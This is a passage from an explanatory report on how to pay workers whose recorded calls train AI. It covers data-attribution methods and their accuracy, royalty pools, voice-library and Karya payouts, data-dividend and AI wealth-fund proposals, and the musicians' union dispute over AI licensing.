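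The company also tests what each agent's records add. Without any of them, the system solves none of 100 test calls. With either Priya's or Dan's records, it solves the same 60 password calls, and having both doesn't help it solve more. Rosa's records let it solve the other 40.

| Rule | Priya | Dan | Rosa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Hours supplied | $6,000 | $3,600 | $2,400 |
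| Measured use (lookups) | $5,400 | $1,800 | $4,800 |
| What the system loses without each agent | $0 | $0 | $12,000 |
| Shapley value | $3,600 | $3,600 | $4,800 |

Dividing the pool equally requires only a list of workers, and dividing it by hours worked requires a log that most employers already keep. Dividing it by how often each worker's calls are used is possible here because the system looks up old calls, and those lookups can be logged. A model trained on the calls leaves no record of which ones it draws on.

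The weights in the fine-tuning formula from the first section could serve as a substitute. If Rosa's hours counted double in training, a split by weighted hours would give Priya $5,000, Dan $3,000 and Rosa $4,000. The developer would have to disclose the weights, but nobody would have to estimate anything.

The fourth rule pays each agent for what the system loses when the company removes that agent's records. The system loses nothing if the company removes only Priya's records or only Dan's, because the two sets cover the same calls, so Rosa receives the whole pool. But if the company removed both sets, the system would lose 60 of its 100 solved calls. Priya and Dan are in the same position as the workers who sell their records individually in Cullen and colleagues' model.

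### Averaging over every order

The *Shapley value* avoids that result. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from cooperation, and Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou applied it to training data in 2019. A contributor's Shapley value is the improvement she brings when she joins the group, averaged over every possible order in which the contributors could join one at a time.

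| Order of joining | Priya adds | Dan adds | Rosa adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya, Dan, Rosa | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Priya, Rosa, Dan | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Dan, Priya, Rosa | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Dan, Rosa, Priya | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Rosa, Priya, Dan | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Rosa, Dan, Priya | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Average | 30 | 30 | 40 |

Priya and Dan share the credit for the password calls, and Rosa keeps all the credit for hers. This seems fair with three people, but if 80 agents had recorded password calls, each would get $90, while Rosa would still get $4,800. The agents who do the most common work are the easiest to replace, and they would get the least.

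Contributors can also raise their share by submitting copies of their records. If Dan submitted his calls again under another name, the password credit would be split among three sets of records. Dan would collect two parts, or $4,800, and Priya would drop to $2,400. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) describes the same problem with two identical sellers, whose equal split becomes two-thirds to one-third once one lists a copy.

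*Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that when copies add nothing, copying pays under the Shapley value but not under the related Banzhaf value. The Banzhaf value averages a contributor's effect over every possible group of the others, counting each group equally. In the example, Dan scores 30 with or without his copy, but the copy lowers Priya's score from 30 to 15, so the total falls from 100 to 85. If the society then scaled the scores up to pay out the whole fixed pool of $12,000, Dan would get about $4,235 instead of $3,600, so copying would still pay.

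Recorded employees would find it hard to submit duplicate recordings, because the employer holds the files. Freelancers who upload their own videos could do it more easily, so a collecting society would need to check for duplicates before dividing the pool.

*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) proposes dividing the royalties for each AI-generated work in proportion to the data owners' Shapley values. These values depend on how probable the work would have been under models trained on different combinations of owners' data.

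Calculating exact shares takes too much computing for large groups because it requires a model for every combination of contributors. Three people have 8 combinations, while a call centre of 100 has about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Grouping the workers into ten teams reduces the number to 1,024, but each team would then have to divide its own share.

### Estimating influence without retraining

*Attribution* means estimating how much each training example contributed to a model or to one of its outputs. *Influence functions* do this without retraining the model. Statisticians had used them for decades before Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to modern machine learning in 2017.

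The calculation starts with one answer from the finished model. For each of the model's settings, a computer works out how much a small change would make that answer more probable. The resulting list of numbers is the answer's *gradient*. The computer then does the same for a recorded call. If the two lists point the same way, training on the call pushed the model towards the answer. The score is

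influence = g(answer)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · g(recorded call)

where g is a gradient and H is a table describing how firmly the training data as a whole hold each setting in place.

In a model with only two settings, a password answer might have the gradient (2, 1), while Priya's call has (2, 1), Dan's (2, 0.9) and Rosa's (−1, 2). Without H, the computer scores each call by multiplying its two numbers by the answer's matching numbers and adding the products, which gives Priya 5, Dan 4.9 and Rosa 0. If the training data constrain the first setting four times as strongly as the second, H⁻¹ divides the first product by four, and the scores become 2, 1.9 and 1.5. Rosa's share of the payment for this answer rises from zero to 28 percent.

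So H matters a great deal, but nobody can calculate it exactly for a large model. For a model with 8 billion settings, H would be a table of 64 quintillion numbers. Practical methods such as EK-FAC, TRAK and LoGra use different shortcuts.

A simpler approach skips gradients and searches the training data for examples that resemble the output, either by matching words or by comparing the meaning of passages. This takes little computing power, but an example can resemble the output without having influenced it. Dan's call may look exactly like the AI's answer even if the model learned the method from Priya. *Content ARCs* (2025), a proposal for automated licensing, makes this point about image generators and calls causal attribution across billions of items an open research problem.

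### How good are the estimates?

The best check is to retrain a model without some of its data and see whether it changes as the scores predicted. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) ran this test with 400 retrainings of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.98 for MAGIC, which works backwards through the whole training run, 0.26 for EK-FAC, and 0.18 for TrackStar, which suits very large datasets. A perfect method would score 1.

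MAGIC needs control of the training run and has to work through it again for each question. The methods that can score many answers with little compute are inaccurate. A society could avoid this problem by asking one question a month about the average of all the system's answers, since the software in *Bergson* can combine answers in this way.

MAGIC, which scores training text by its effect on a model, might be practical for a company that fine-tunes a model on its own calls. Quirke and colleagues used it on a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 130 million tokens. Seven or eight call-center agents would say and hear about that much in a year, at 150 words a minute and six hours of calls a day. Removing the tenth of the text that MAGIC scored highest damaged the model's performance 21 times as much as removing a random tenth.

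General-purpose models are much further out of reach. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents software that can run attribution on models with up to 110 billion settings, using four high-end chips. But its accuracy was tested only on models with up to 7 billion settings, and on 512 passages containing about 65,000 tokens in all, which is less text than most novels. The best result on GPT-2 was a correlation of 0.845 with retraining. These tests give little evidence about whether payments for a much larger model would be right.

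Repetition is a particular problem for recorded work, because hundreds of agents may explain the same password reset. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model made-up facts, so they knew exactly which documents had taught each fact. With one document per fact, the attribution method TRAK found the right document about 90 percent of the time. With 50 documents per fact, it found fewer than 10 percent of them. EK-FAC, another attribution method, fell from 70 to 45 percent. Adding irrelevant documents that resembled the question reduced TRAK's score to almost zero.

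The same researchers then changed two steps of the calculation, which raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, so the methods may improve quickly. The researchers still advise caution in using the scores to assign credit. Their main comparison took about 2,400 hours of computing on high-end chips, for one modest model and small sets of documents.

In their test, plain word matching beat most of the sophisticated methods because the made-up facts contained distinctive words, which are rare in ordinary phone calls. *DataDignity* (2026) tested search methods on two models with 8 billion parameters. The methods did well when users asked plain questions, but performance could drop sharply when the questions were indirect or full of noise. In some conditions, the best search method scored below 15 out of 100. A model trained specifically to identify sources did much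 better on these questions, but it needs training examples where the right source is already known.

### Moving the score

Even an accurate method could fail once money depended on it. In *FU-AUTHOR*, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) examined what a developer could do while following every rule. They trained a small model on 20 books, treating 15 as owed royalties and five as free to use. At first the 15 authors received 72 cents of each dollar in the pool. Ordinary further training cut their share by 62.5 percent when TRAK calculated the payments and by 16.7 percent when LoGra did.

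The developer in this test never saw the attribution scores and did not touch the authors' data. The altered model still wrote in the authors' styles, according to an AI judge, but it became noticeably worse at predicting their actual text. The model is tiny, and a company might not accept that loss of quality. But a milder version cut the TRAK payments by 36 percent with a smaller loss, and an auditor would struggle to prove that the company had altered the model to save money.

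Contributors have the opposite incentive. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (2024) considers data suppliers who alter their data so that it ranks among the most influential examples, under a rule that pays only for those at the top. A split by hours is safer in both respects, because the developer can't change the split by training the model differently, and a supplier can raise her share only by supplying more hours, which someone can check.

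### How music licensors use attribution

STIM, the Swedish music society whose AI licence came up in the last section, splits the money paid for training equally among all the works in the licence. It divides the money from the AI's songs by attribution, using software such as that of its preferred supplier, Sureel. If the attribution scores aren't reliable enough, STIM divides that money according to how the service used each work in training. STIM describes attribution as relatively new and untested.

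Under STIM's *License for AI services*, the AI company must report how much each recording influenced each song, along with the works' standard codes. If workers' recordings were numbered, as proposed in the last section, a workers' society could ask for a similar report.

STIM's caution seems justified. In *What's a Credit Worth?*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested two attribution methods on an AI music generator trained on 22 artists' catalogues. They retrained the generator 22 times, leaving out one artist each time, and compared the effect on 200 generated pieces with each method's scores. The methods ranked the artists about equally well, but the sizes of their scores differed roughly a thousandfold. For several artists, one method gave a positive influence and the other a negative one.

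A royalty based on such scores makes an artist's income partly random, which is a real cost to someone with rent to pay. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the royalty depend on the quality of the measurement:

royalty rate = [S ÷ (1 + S)] ÷ risk aversion

S is the ratio of the true variation in an artist's contribution to the error in measuring it. For the typical artist, S was about 0.05. With a risk aversion of 2, the royalty rate is 2.4 percent of the revenue that the scores assign to her, and a fixed fee makes up the rest of her pay. If S rose to 1, the rate would be 25 percent. At most one of the 22 artists had scores precise enough for a royalty to do better than a fixed fee. In a second test, with 100 artists and written melodies, no artist had scores that precise.

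The formula assumes that matching pay to contribution has some value beyond profit. If the platform cared only about profit, the best contract in the model would be a fixed fee for everyone, however good the scores. The case for a steady payment is even stronger for most recorded workers, because they have less income to fall back on than a record label.

*A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a compromise for writers, in which everyone in the training data gets a general fee and a writer gets a small extra payment when the AI suggests something very close to a rare creative element of their work. In a call centre, Rosa, Priya and Dan would all share the general fee, and Rosa could earn a bonus if the AI used her unusual solution to a billing problem. The society would need to trace only the rare cases, which are probably the easiest to trace.

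### Payments that already run

Voice libraries can pay for each use without attribution, because the customer chooses the voice. ElevenLabs, an AI audio company, lets people upload a clone of their own voice, set its price tier and permitted uses, and earn money whenever another customer generates speech with it. They can withdraw the voice, but may have to give up to two years' notice.

Voice Library payments began in 2024 and passed $1 million that year, according to ElevenLabs' *We crossed $1M in Voice Library Payouts*. They reached $11 million by November 2025 and $22 million six months later, shared among more than 10,400 people (ElevenLabs, 2026). That is an average of about $2,100 each since the scheme began. Stripe's *Behind the scenes*, from when the total was about $4 million, mentions top earners who made more than $10,000 a month. A year at $10,000 a month would be about 57 times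 the average contributor's total earnings.

ElevenLabs also profiles a voice actor who earned more from the library than from her previous five years of acting. But it says producing an audiobook with a library voice costs under $100, compared with more than $3,000 for a traditional production, which one of its publishers could not afford. The voice's owner can't receive more than the customer paid. Actors with popular voices can make up the difference through volume, but a narrator who never joined the library gets nothing.

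Karya, a non-profit based in Bengaluru, hires mostly poor and rural Indians to record speech and do other data work, and gives them the proceeds when it resells a dataset. Its chief executive explains in *A conversation with Manu Chopra of Karya* (Samarthya-Howard, 2025) that about $75 of the first customer's $100 goes to the workers and the rest covers costs. If a second customer pays $100, the workers get all of it, split by hours worked. Someone who recorded 6 of a dataset's 600 hours would get 1 percent.

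Resale royalties depend on keeping the right to resell the dataset. Chopra says that a customer who wants a dataset exclusively might pay ten times as much. If Karya passed on three-quarters of that, the workers would get $750 at once. With an ordinary sale, they would need seven resales to earn more. A worker in debt might reasonably prefer the exclusive deal.

TIME reported that by 2023 Karya had paid $116,000 in royalties to about 4,000 workers, an average of $29 each. None of the workers the TIME reporter met in two villages had received any, because they had only just started. Karya's minimum pay of $5 an hour, nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage, made more difference to them. By July 2026 Karya had paid $4.42 million in wages and signed up more than 200,000 workers, but its published figures include no total for royalties.

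Commercial buyers usually prefer to buy data outright. Policy Circle's *AI training data raises a worker ownership question* describes a garment factory in Karur, in southern India, where 60 of 200 workers wear cameras. One earns about ₹10,000 (a little over $100) a month on top of his wages for filming himself ironing, with no claim on later sales. The article, written by two economists, suggests that buyers resist royalties partly because videos are harder to track once they have been used to train a model. Karya avoids this problem by charging when it hands over the files. The photo agency Shutterstock does something similar and pays contributors 20 percent of its AI licensing revenue, according to *Who Owns the Output?* (2025).

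### What music streaming learned

Streaming services count every play, yet musicians still argue about how to divide the money. Suppose two subscribers each put $10 into the pool. One plays a pop star 900 times and the other plays a folk singer 100 times. Under the usual *pro-rata* rule, the service divides the pool by each artist's share of all plays, so the pop star gets $18 and the folk singer gets $2. Under a *user-centred* rule, each subscriber's money goes only to the artists that subscriber played, so each artist gets $10. SoundCloud introduced a version of the user-centred rule for independent artists in 2021.

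An AI system that several companies pay for by subscription would raise the same question. If one company uses it for 9,000 password calls and another for 1,000 billing disputes, and both pay the same fee, a pro-rata split sends 90 percent of the money to the agents who recorded password calls. A user-centred split gives them half and the agents who recorded billing disputes the other half. Zhang and colleagues argue that uniform rules such as pro-rata do the most harm to artists with a distinctive style, who are the first to leave. Specialists like Rosa might also leave first.

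Small payments are another problem. Since 2024 Spotify has paid nothing on a recording until it gets 1,000 plays in a year, and the money goes to more popular recordings instead. This saves the cost of tiny transfers but takes money from the people who earn least from the service. A workers' society could carry small balances forward until they were worth sending.

The cost of finding people also limits how small a royalty can usefully be. If it costs $3 a year to keep one former agent's address and bank details up to date, that takes 0.6 percent of a $500 royalty but 10.3 percent of a $29 one, slightly more than ASCAP's 10 percent. Below some amount, a payment into a health or pension plan does more good than a cheque.

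American streaming services couldn't match $424 million in royalties to songwriters. The law eventually lets the songwriters' society divide unclaimed money by market share, so the largest publishers gain when records are poor. They also have the most influence over how hard the society looks for the people it owes. Recorded workers should decide in advance where unclaimed money goes, and it should not go to the employer who lost track of the workers. A fund for displaced staff would be better.

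### Does payment by volume reward filler?

If a society pays by the hour or the word, people may supply more of them without adding anything useful. Spotify, for example, counts a play after 30 seconds, so for years someone could cut an hour of rain noise into dozens of short tracks and collect a royalty on each. In 2024 it began requiring noise recordings to last at least two minutes. AI makes padding much easier. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding by the streaming service Deezer that 44 percent of newly uploaded tracks were AI-generated. STIM's licence requires AI companies to ensure that their songs don't erode the royalty pool.

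*If AI businesses use your content or data*, a proposal from the online creative platform HITRECORD, would divide the pool by ranking the inputs to each AI output and paying the most important ones the most. The company would put part of the revenue from each output into the pool, perhaps half, as YouTube does with its advertising revenue. HITRECORD argues that equal payments would be minuscule and that ranking would keep rewarding good ideas and hard work. It conceded that the technology to rank inputs did not yet exist, and the methods tested since are still too unreliable to use for payments.

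Quality checks are a more practical defence. A Karya worker in the village of Alahalli earned a 50 percent bonus once someone had validated her voice clips, and her project capped each person at 1,287 recordings. Microsoft researcher Kalika Bali, an unpaid member of Karya's oversight board, said that Karya's data typically had an error rate below 1 percent. Caps and checks are cruder than attribution, but workers can understand them and challenge mistakes.

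The objection is also weaker for recorded employees than for people who upload recordings to earn money. A support agent can't create extra customers, and a manager will notice if she drags out her calls. Nobody can pad a recording that already exists, so a pool for past calls can pay by the hour without encouraging filler. The harder problem with past calls is that an hour from the best agent counts the same as an hour from the worst. The employer already has the survey scores and rankings it used to pick training examples, and the society could use those scores to pay better agents a modest premium.

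## Would a data dividend reach the workers who are replaced?

A *data dividend* is a payment to the public, or to a broad class of people, funded by a charge on those who profit from data. Unlike a royalty pool, it can work without a list of workers or a rule for splitting the money. Versions differ in who pays the charge, what it is based on, and who receives the money. A government could charge only AI developers or every business that uses AI. It could set the charge by the word or by revenue, or collect it in company shares. It could pay every resident, or only people who have lost work.

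Most data dividend proposals would pay everyone the same amount. A replaced support agent would therefore get a payment without having to prove anything, but it would be no larger than the payment to someone who kept their job.

### A tenth of a cent per word

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made the idea of a data dividend prominent in 2019 when he proposed one for Californians in a major policy speech. He did not specify who would pay or how much, and the proposal never became law.

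*Artificial Intelligence Can't Work Without Our Data* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2023) sets out a detailed national plan called the AI Dividend. Large technology companies would pay a fee, starting at $0.001 a word, for everything their AI generates if it was trained on public data. Every few months the Commerce Department would divide the whole fund equally among US residents. Hobbyists and small businesses would pay nothing. In return for the fee, companies would get a compulsory licence to train on public data, so nobody could refuse to let them use it.

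The two computer scientists expected the fees to pay each person a couple of hundred dollars a year. Paying $200 to each of about 340 million residents would take $68 billion a year, or the fees on 68 trillion words. That is about 550 words per resident per day.

Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot and receives 1,000 words a day would generate about $30 a month in fees. The company would have to more than double its price or shorten its answers, so it would probably produce fewer words.

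The fee would also apply to a support company's AI, because such systems usually start from a model pretrained on public text. If the AI answered a million calls a year with 300 words each, the fee would be $300,000, as much as the support centre in the earlier example spent on computing and maintenance. Divided equally among everyone in the country, that is less than a tenth of a cent per person. The 100 agents who lost their jobs would together receive about 9 cents of it, plus their equal shares of everyone else's fees.

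Raghavan and Schneier chose equal shares because, they argued, even AI companies can't tell who contributed to which output, and paying by the word would encourage people to produce endless drivel.

### When dividends follow the value of the data

Much of the discussion in 2019 assumed that people whose data helped the AI more should be paid more. Vincent, Li and colleagues (2019) simulated such payments in *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"*. They trained small models on ten datasets, for tasks such as filtering spam, predicting income and telling good reviews from bad ones. They scored each record with influence functions and converted the scores into money.

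Some records make a model worse and get negative scores, and the payments depend heavily on how the formula handles those scores. Suppose four people share $300 and their scores are 4, 2, 0 and −98. One formula, *shift*, subtracts the lowest score from every score and pays in proportion to the new scores. The payments are $102, $100, $98 and nothing. Another, *clipping*, counts negative scores as zero, so the payments are $200, $100, nothing and nothing.

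Vincent and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if everyone gets the same amount and 100 if one person gets everything. American incomes scored 39.1. When each person had supplied one record, the shift formula gave nearly equal dividends. Clipping, and a formula that rewarded harmful records as much as helpful ones, produced scores of around 80 in some cases. In one simulation with an average payment of $1, a few people got $25 to $50.

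Payments for Amazon and Yelp reviews were very unequal even at a flat rate per review, because some people write far more reviews than others. Adding up each reviewer's scores before applying shift lowered the index to 1.6 at most.

The formulas also favoured some groups over others. On the income data, rewarding harmful and helpful records alike gave the median man 2.5 times as much as the median woman. On a set of German credit records, it gave people under 40 1.5 times as much as older people.

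The study is a working draft from before the era of large language models, and its influence scores for the one neural network it tested had a correlation of only 0.24 with the effect of actually removing records. It is therefore weak evidence about what any particular formula would pay today. But it shows that a technical choice with no obvious political meaning can decide who gets the money, and an equal dividend avoids that choice.

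### Shares instead of fees

Since 2025, several American politicians and AI companies have proposed funds to share the gains from AI, often by giving the public shares in the companies. Senator Kelly's office published a plan in 2025 for a fund that leading AI companies would pay into. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth and could pay out the returns in cash. OpenAI left open where the money would come from, and it describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier suggested that large companies hand over shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value every year, according to Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*.

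Senator Bernie Sanders went much further in June with a bill, the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). It would give the government half of every AI or robotics business with more than $200 million in annual sales. A company with 100 shares, for example, would have to issue the government another 100. Its rationale is that AI draws its value from "humanity's collective intelligence". This argument is based on contribution, but it counts everyone as a contributor, and the bill makes no special provision for people whose work trained the AI.

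Each year Congress could spend up to 5 percent of the fund's value on direct payments, health care, education and housing. Sanders's office put the fund at $7 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware. Five percent of that is $350 billion, or about $1,000 per person, which matches the senator's estimate. But Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could not sell its shares, so the cash would have to come from AI companies' dividends. Many of these companies make no profit. If they paid out 1 percent of their value, each person would get about $200.

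President Trump has instead discussed voluntary government stakes in AI companies. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2 percent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. That is about $176 per American, and a fund that paid out 5 percent of the stake's value each year would send each person about $9. In July OpenAI was reportedly considering giving the government 5 percent of the company, though Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) describes the talks as very preliminary. No other major developer had indicated it would join.

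None of this was law by late August, when the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) noted that the Sanders bill could face a constitutional challenge and that the White House had published no details of its own idea. In Texas, the Democratic Senate nominee James Talarico has campaigned on an AI dividend, telling a crowd that if companies use the public's collective intellectual property, "then we want our royalty checks", according to Knight's *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center* (2026).

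Public ownership could help replaced workers in a way that a fee can't, by giving the public a say in company decisions. Under the Sanders bill, a seven-member commission would vote the shares and appoint directors, who could put workers' welfare ahead of profit. Sanders said the directors could try to stop decisions that cause widespread job losses. The economist Dean Baker objects that voting shares would give that power to the president, since the Supreme Court now lets presidents fire officials whom Congress meant to protect. The fund would also give the public a financial interest in replacing workers, because its shares would rise in value as AI took over more jobs.

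### What Alaska has paid

Alaska owns much of the oil in the state and has put part of the revenue into its Permanent Fund since the 1970s. The fund invests the money, and nearly every resident, including children, receives a yearly dividend from the earnings. The Sanders bill lists payments of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025.

These payments are large enough to matter to a poor family. IPPR's *A citizen's income and wealth fund for the UK* reports that, on one measure, Alaska had the most equal incomes of any state and the fewest households living on under $10,000 a year, although the dividend was not the only reason.

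Politicians can still cut the dividend. In 2016 Alaska's governor vetoed about half of that year's money to protect the state budget, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that the dividend must compete with other spending. In 1991 conservative legislators ended Sweden's fund, which had drawn on taxes on company profits in the 1980s, according to The Intercept (2018). A People's Policy Project (2018) plan for an American national fund would give each citizen a share that they could not sell. That might make the fund harder to abolish, because people would lose something they own.

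Alaska also had a clearer claim to its oil than the public has to AI. The state owned the oil before anyone drilled for it, whereas most training data already belong to somebody, often an employer. And Alaska saves some of its oil money, while the AI Dividend would pay out everything it collects, so it would have no savings if the fees stopped coming in.

An oil worker who loses his job gets the same dividend as everyone else in Alaska, and he loses it if he leaves the state to find work.

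### A cheque against a lost career

A worker who earned $50,000 a year loses about $70,000 over 20 years after a mass layoff in a strong economy, based on the average loss that Davis and von Wachter found for long-serving men. The table compares that loss with equal dividends paid every year for 20 years, discounting later payments by 5 percent a year, as Davis and von Wachter did. The third row assumes that the government takes a 5 percent stake in the companies in the Sanders bill instead of a half stake, which would cut the dividend to a tenth.

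| Dividend | Per year | Value over 20 years | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Dividend | $200 | $2,500 | 4 percent |
| Sanders bill, by his estimate | $1,000 | $12,500 | 18 percent |
| 5 percent stakes in the same companies | $100 | $1,250 | 2 percent |
| Alaska's average, 2022 to 2025 | $1,825 | $22,700 | 32 percent |

Even a dividend as large as Alaska's would cover less than a third of the loss, and it would arrive too slowly for workers who need the money in the first few years.

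An equal dividend would reach people whom every other scheme misses. A new insurer that runs on AI would escape a charge on replaced jobs because it never had workers to replace, but it would owe a fee on AI output from its first day. The people it would once have hired could never prove a loss, but they would still get the dividend.

### Workers in other countries

Many of the people with the strongest claims live outside the United States. *The AI Dividend*, a short blog post, objects to the Raghavan and Schneier plan because AI companies took data from people everywhere, while the plan would pay only people in America. Raghavan and Schneier had already addressed this by suggesting that each country could charge its own fee on AI used within its borders, much as European countries collect VAT on American services.

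A fee on AI use would share the money according to where people use AI rather than where the data came from. If an AI took over the calls that Filipino support agents answer for American customers, the fee would go to the United States, and the Philippines would get no revenue from the system that replaced its agents.

Poorer countries would also collect less from the AI their own people use. If residents received an average of 50 words a day, the $0.001 fee would pay each of them about $18 a year. A fund that holds shares is no better for these residents, since the Sanders bill provides only for people in the United States.

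### Captured capital

The law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa proposes a fund that would pay displaced workers worldwide. She uses the term *captured capital* for data that employers collect from workers under pressure and use to automate their jobs. She also argues that foreign workers can expect little from American law. In 1991 the Supreme Court held that a ban on job discrimination did not protect a man whom an American company had hired in the United States, moved to Saudi Arabia and then fired.

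Her essay offers three remedies, which could work together. Workers could elect councils with a say in how their company uses their data, on the theory that the data are a stake in the business. Unions could license data for a whole industry, as the actors' union did with an AI voice company. Companies that automate could also pay for a guaranteed income for the people they displace.

Ajunwa sees drawbacks in both councils and licensing. Councils might focus on immediate pay and miss the later consequences of a deal. Licensing across borders would need international unions, and few exist. A guaranteed income avoids putting a price on anyone's data because it rests on a right to a livelihood.

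Under Ajunwa's proposal, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for workers' rights, would ask its member countries to fund payments to displaced workers by taxing companies that plan to automate. The ILO and the World Bank might manage the money together. Ajunwa's model is a vaccination fund that sells bonds backed by legally binding government pledges. Borrowing would help displaced workers because the fund could pay them in the first years after a layoff and collect the tax later.

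The charge is the weak point. Ajunwa gives no rate, and the ILO cannot make countries impose a tax. A company can also deny that it plans to automate, and the insurer that starts with AI has nothing to automate. Elsewhere in the essay, she describes the payers as companies that use workers' data to automate. That fits captured capital better, but it might not cover a company that buys a finished system trained on another company's workers. A charge on all commercial use of AI would be harder to avoid, and it could also apply to companies that did not record workers themselves.

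### Paying the people who lost work

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, proposed an "AI dividend" while running for Congress. His plan includes a tax on AI use, measured in tokens, and payments would start only "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers" (Axios, *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth*, 2026).

The government would also take *warrants* in leading AI companies, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. If a share costs $100 today and the warrant price is $300, the public gets nothing unless the share rises above $300. If it reaches $500, the public gains $200 a share. Citizens Union's *AI Is Moving Fast* explains that the warrants would pay off only if the companies were wildly successful at replacing human labour. This ties the payout to the replacement of workers more closely than ordinary shares do.

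The plan's triggers time the payments well but do not target the workers who are replaced. The money would go to Americans in general, with some for retraining and public oversight of AI. A national trigger could also miss the collapse of a single occupation. If an occupation with a million workers lost half its jobs and none of the displaced workers found new work, national unemployment would rise by only about 0.3 percentage points.

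A fund could instead track employment in each occupation. If employment among claims handlers fell by a tenth in two years, for example, anyone who had recently worked as one could claim half the difference between their old and new pay. A handler whose pay fell from $50,000 to $35,000 would get $7,500 a year. If 2 million people made similar claims, the payments would cost $15 billion a year. Taking that from the $68 billion AI Dividend would cut everyone's cheque from $200 to about $156.

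Because nobody would have to prove that AI caused the layoff, the scheme would also pay some people who lost work to a recession or to cheaper labour abroad. Every AI user would pay into the fund, so an employer would have no reason to lay off younger workers first, as it might if it had to cover each person's losses itself. But people who were never hired would get only the $156, and workers whose jobs fit no standard occupation might not qualify for more.

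An equal dividend is easier to defend politically than one aimed at replaced workers. The United States has a long-running programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade, but the Labor Department had to establish that trade caused the job losses in each group that applied. It stopped approving new groups in 2022, when Congress let the authority lapse. Alaska's equal dividend has shrunk, but every resident who votes has a reason to defend it. Former claims handlers who wanted a targeted payment would have to persuade 340 million people to give up $44 a year each.

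## Who would bargain for recorded workers?

Former claims handlers would have a better chance of winning a targeted payment if an organisation campaigned for it. The other schemes need an organisation too, because somebody has to negotiate the baseline, grant the licence or choose the rule for dividing the pool. Five kinds of organisation could do this for recorded workers.

| Body | What it can withhold | Whom it represents | Who pays for it |
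|---|---|---|---|
| Union | Labour and new recordings | Staff in the workplaces that recognise it | Members, through dues |
| Works council | Agreement to a recording system | Current staff of one company or site | The employer |
| Data cooperative | The files its members hand over | People who join | Members, customers and grant-givers |
| Data trust | One particular body of data | The people the data describe | Grant-givers or data users |
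| Coalition of information producers | Its members' archives and new work | Professionals and organisations that join | Its members, or a cut of licence fees |

A union can withhold the most, because its members can stop working as well as refuse to be recorded. It has much less power over recordings that a company already holds, as American musicians are finding out.

### Musicians and their old recordings

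The American Federation of Musicians (AFM), which won the record royalty in 1944, is again fighting over recordings that may replace players. In 2024 the big record companies sued Suno and Udio, whose AI systems generate songs, for training on the record companies' recordings without permission. Late in 2025 Universal settled with Udio, and Warner settled with both. The settlements made the AI companies licensees. In June 2026 the union sued Universal and Warner, alleging that the session musicians on the records had received nothing.

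The case depends on a "new use" clause whose earliest versions date from the 1940s. According to the American Federation of Musicians' *Complaint and Jury Trial Demand*, a company that uses a record for a purpose outside the main contract must pay the musicians what they would have earned under the union's agreement for that purpose. It must also tell the union which recordings it licensed, which artists are on them and who received the licence. The clause covers records made under the contract since January 1954, so it can help players who retired long ago.

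Warner replies that the clause requires no payment for AI training. If a record is used in an advertisement, the musicians get the fee for a commercial recording session. But the union has no agreement with the labels on AI training, so the clause "has nothing to point to", according to Warner's letter in Complete Music Update's *Warner Music insists ‘new use’ clause in union agreement doesn’t mean musicians* (2026). Mixmag's *Warner Music asks court to throw out musicians' union lawsuit* reports that Warner's lawyers told the court the musicians had therefore suffered no injury.

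On that reading, the clause protects musicians against uses the industry already has a price for and gives them nothing for uses nobody foresaw, which would be strange for a clause about new uses. But Warner has a point that the contract contains no figure for AI, and a judge who sided with the union would have to find one. The contract already gives musicians a percentage of licence income for some uses, such as video games. If it had also given them 5 percent for every unlisted use, a $50 million AI licence would have paid them $2.5 million without a lawsuit. The union's demand for a list of the recordings looks stronger than its demand for money, because a list doesn't depend on a price.

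As of mid-September, the judge had not ruled on the labels' request to dismiss the case, according to Houghton (2026) in *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts*. If he refuses it, the labels may have to disclose the licences and the recordings they handed over. If he grants it, bargaining will be the musicians' only remaining option.

The American Federation of Musicians already bargains for recording musicians. *Musicians Take On A.I* (Elsila, 2026) reports that new talks on the main recording contract opened in March 2026 with a rally in Times Square, where musicians chanted "If A.I. learns, we should earn!" In October the union launched a campaign, "Human Made, Human Paid", to demand consent, credit and compensation whenever AI developers use musicians' work. The campaign's website, *Human Made Human Paid*, gives November 3 as the date for talks with Universal, Sony,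 Warner and Disney's Hollywood Records to resume, and reports no agreement.

The union's 70,000 members can refuse to play on new records, but they can't take back the decades of recordings the labels already own. In their lawsuit, the labels said they had learned that Suno used "millions" of their recordings. A strike would therefore hurt the labels by disrupting future releases, but the AI companies would still have the material they most need.

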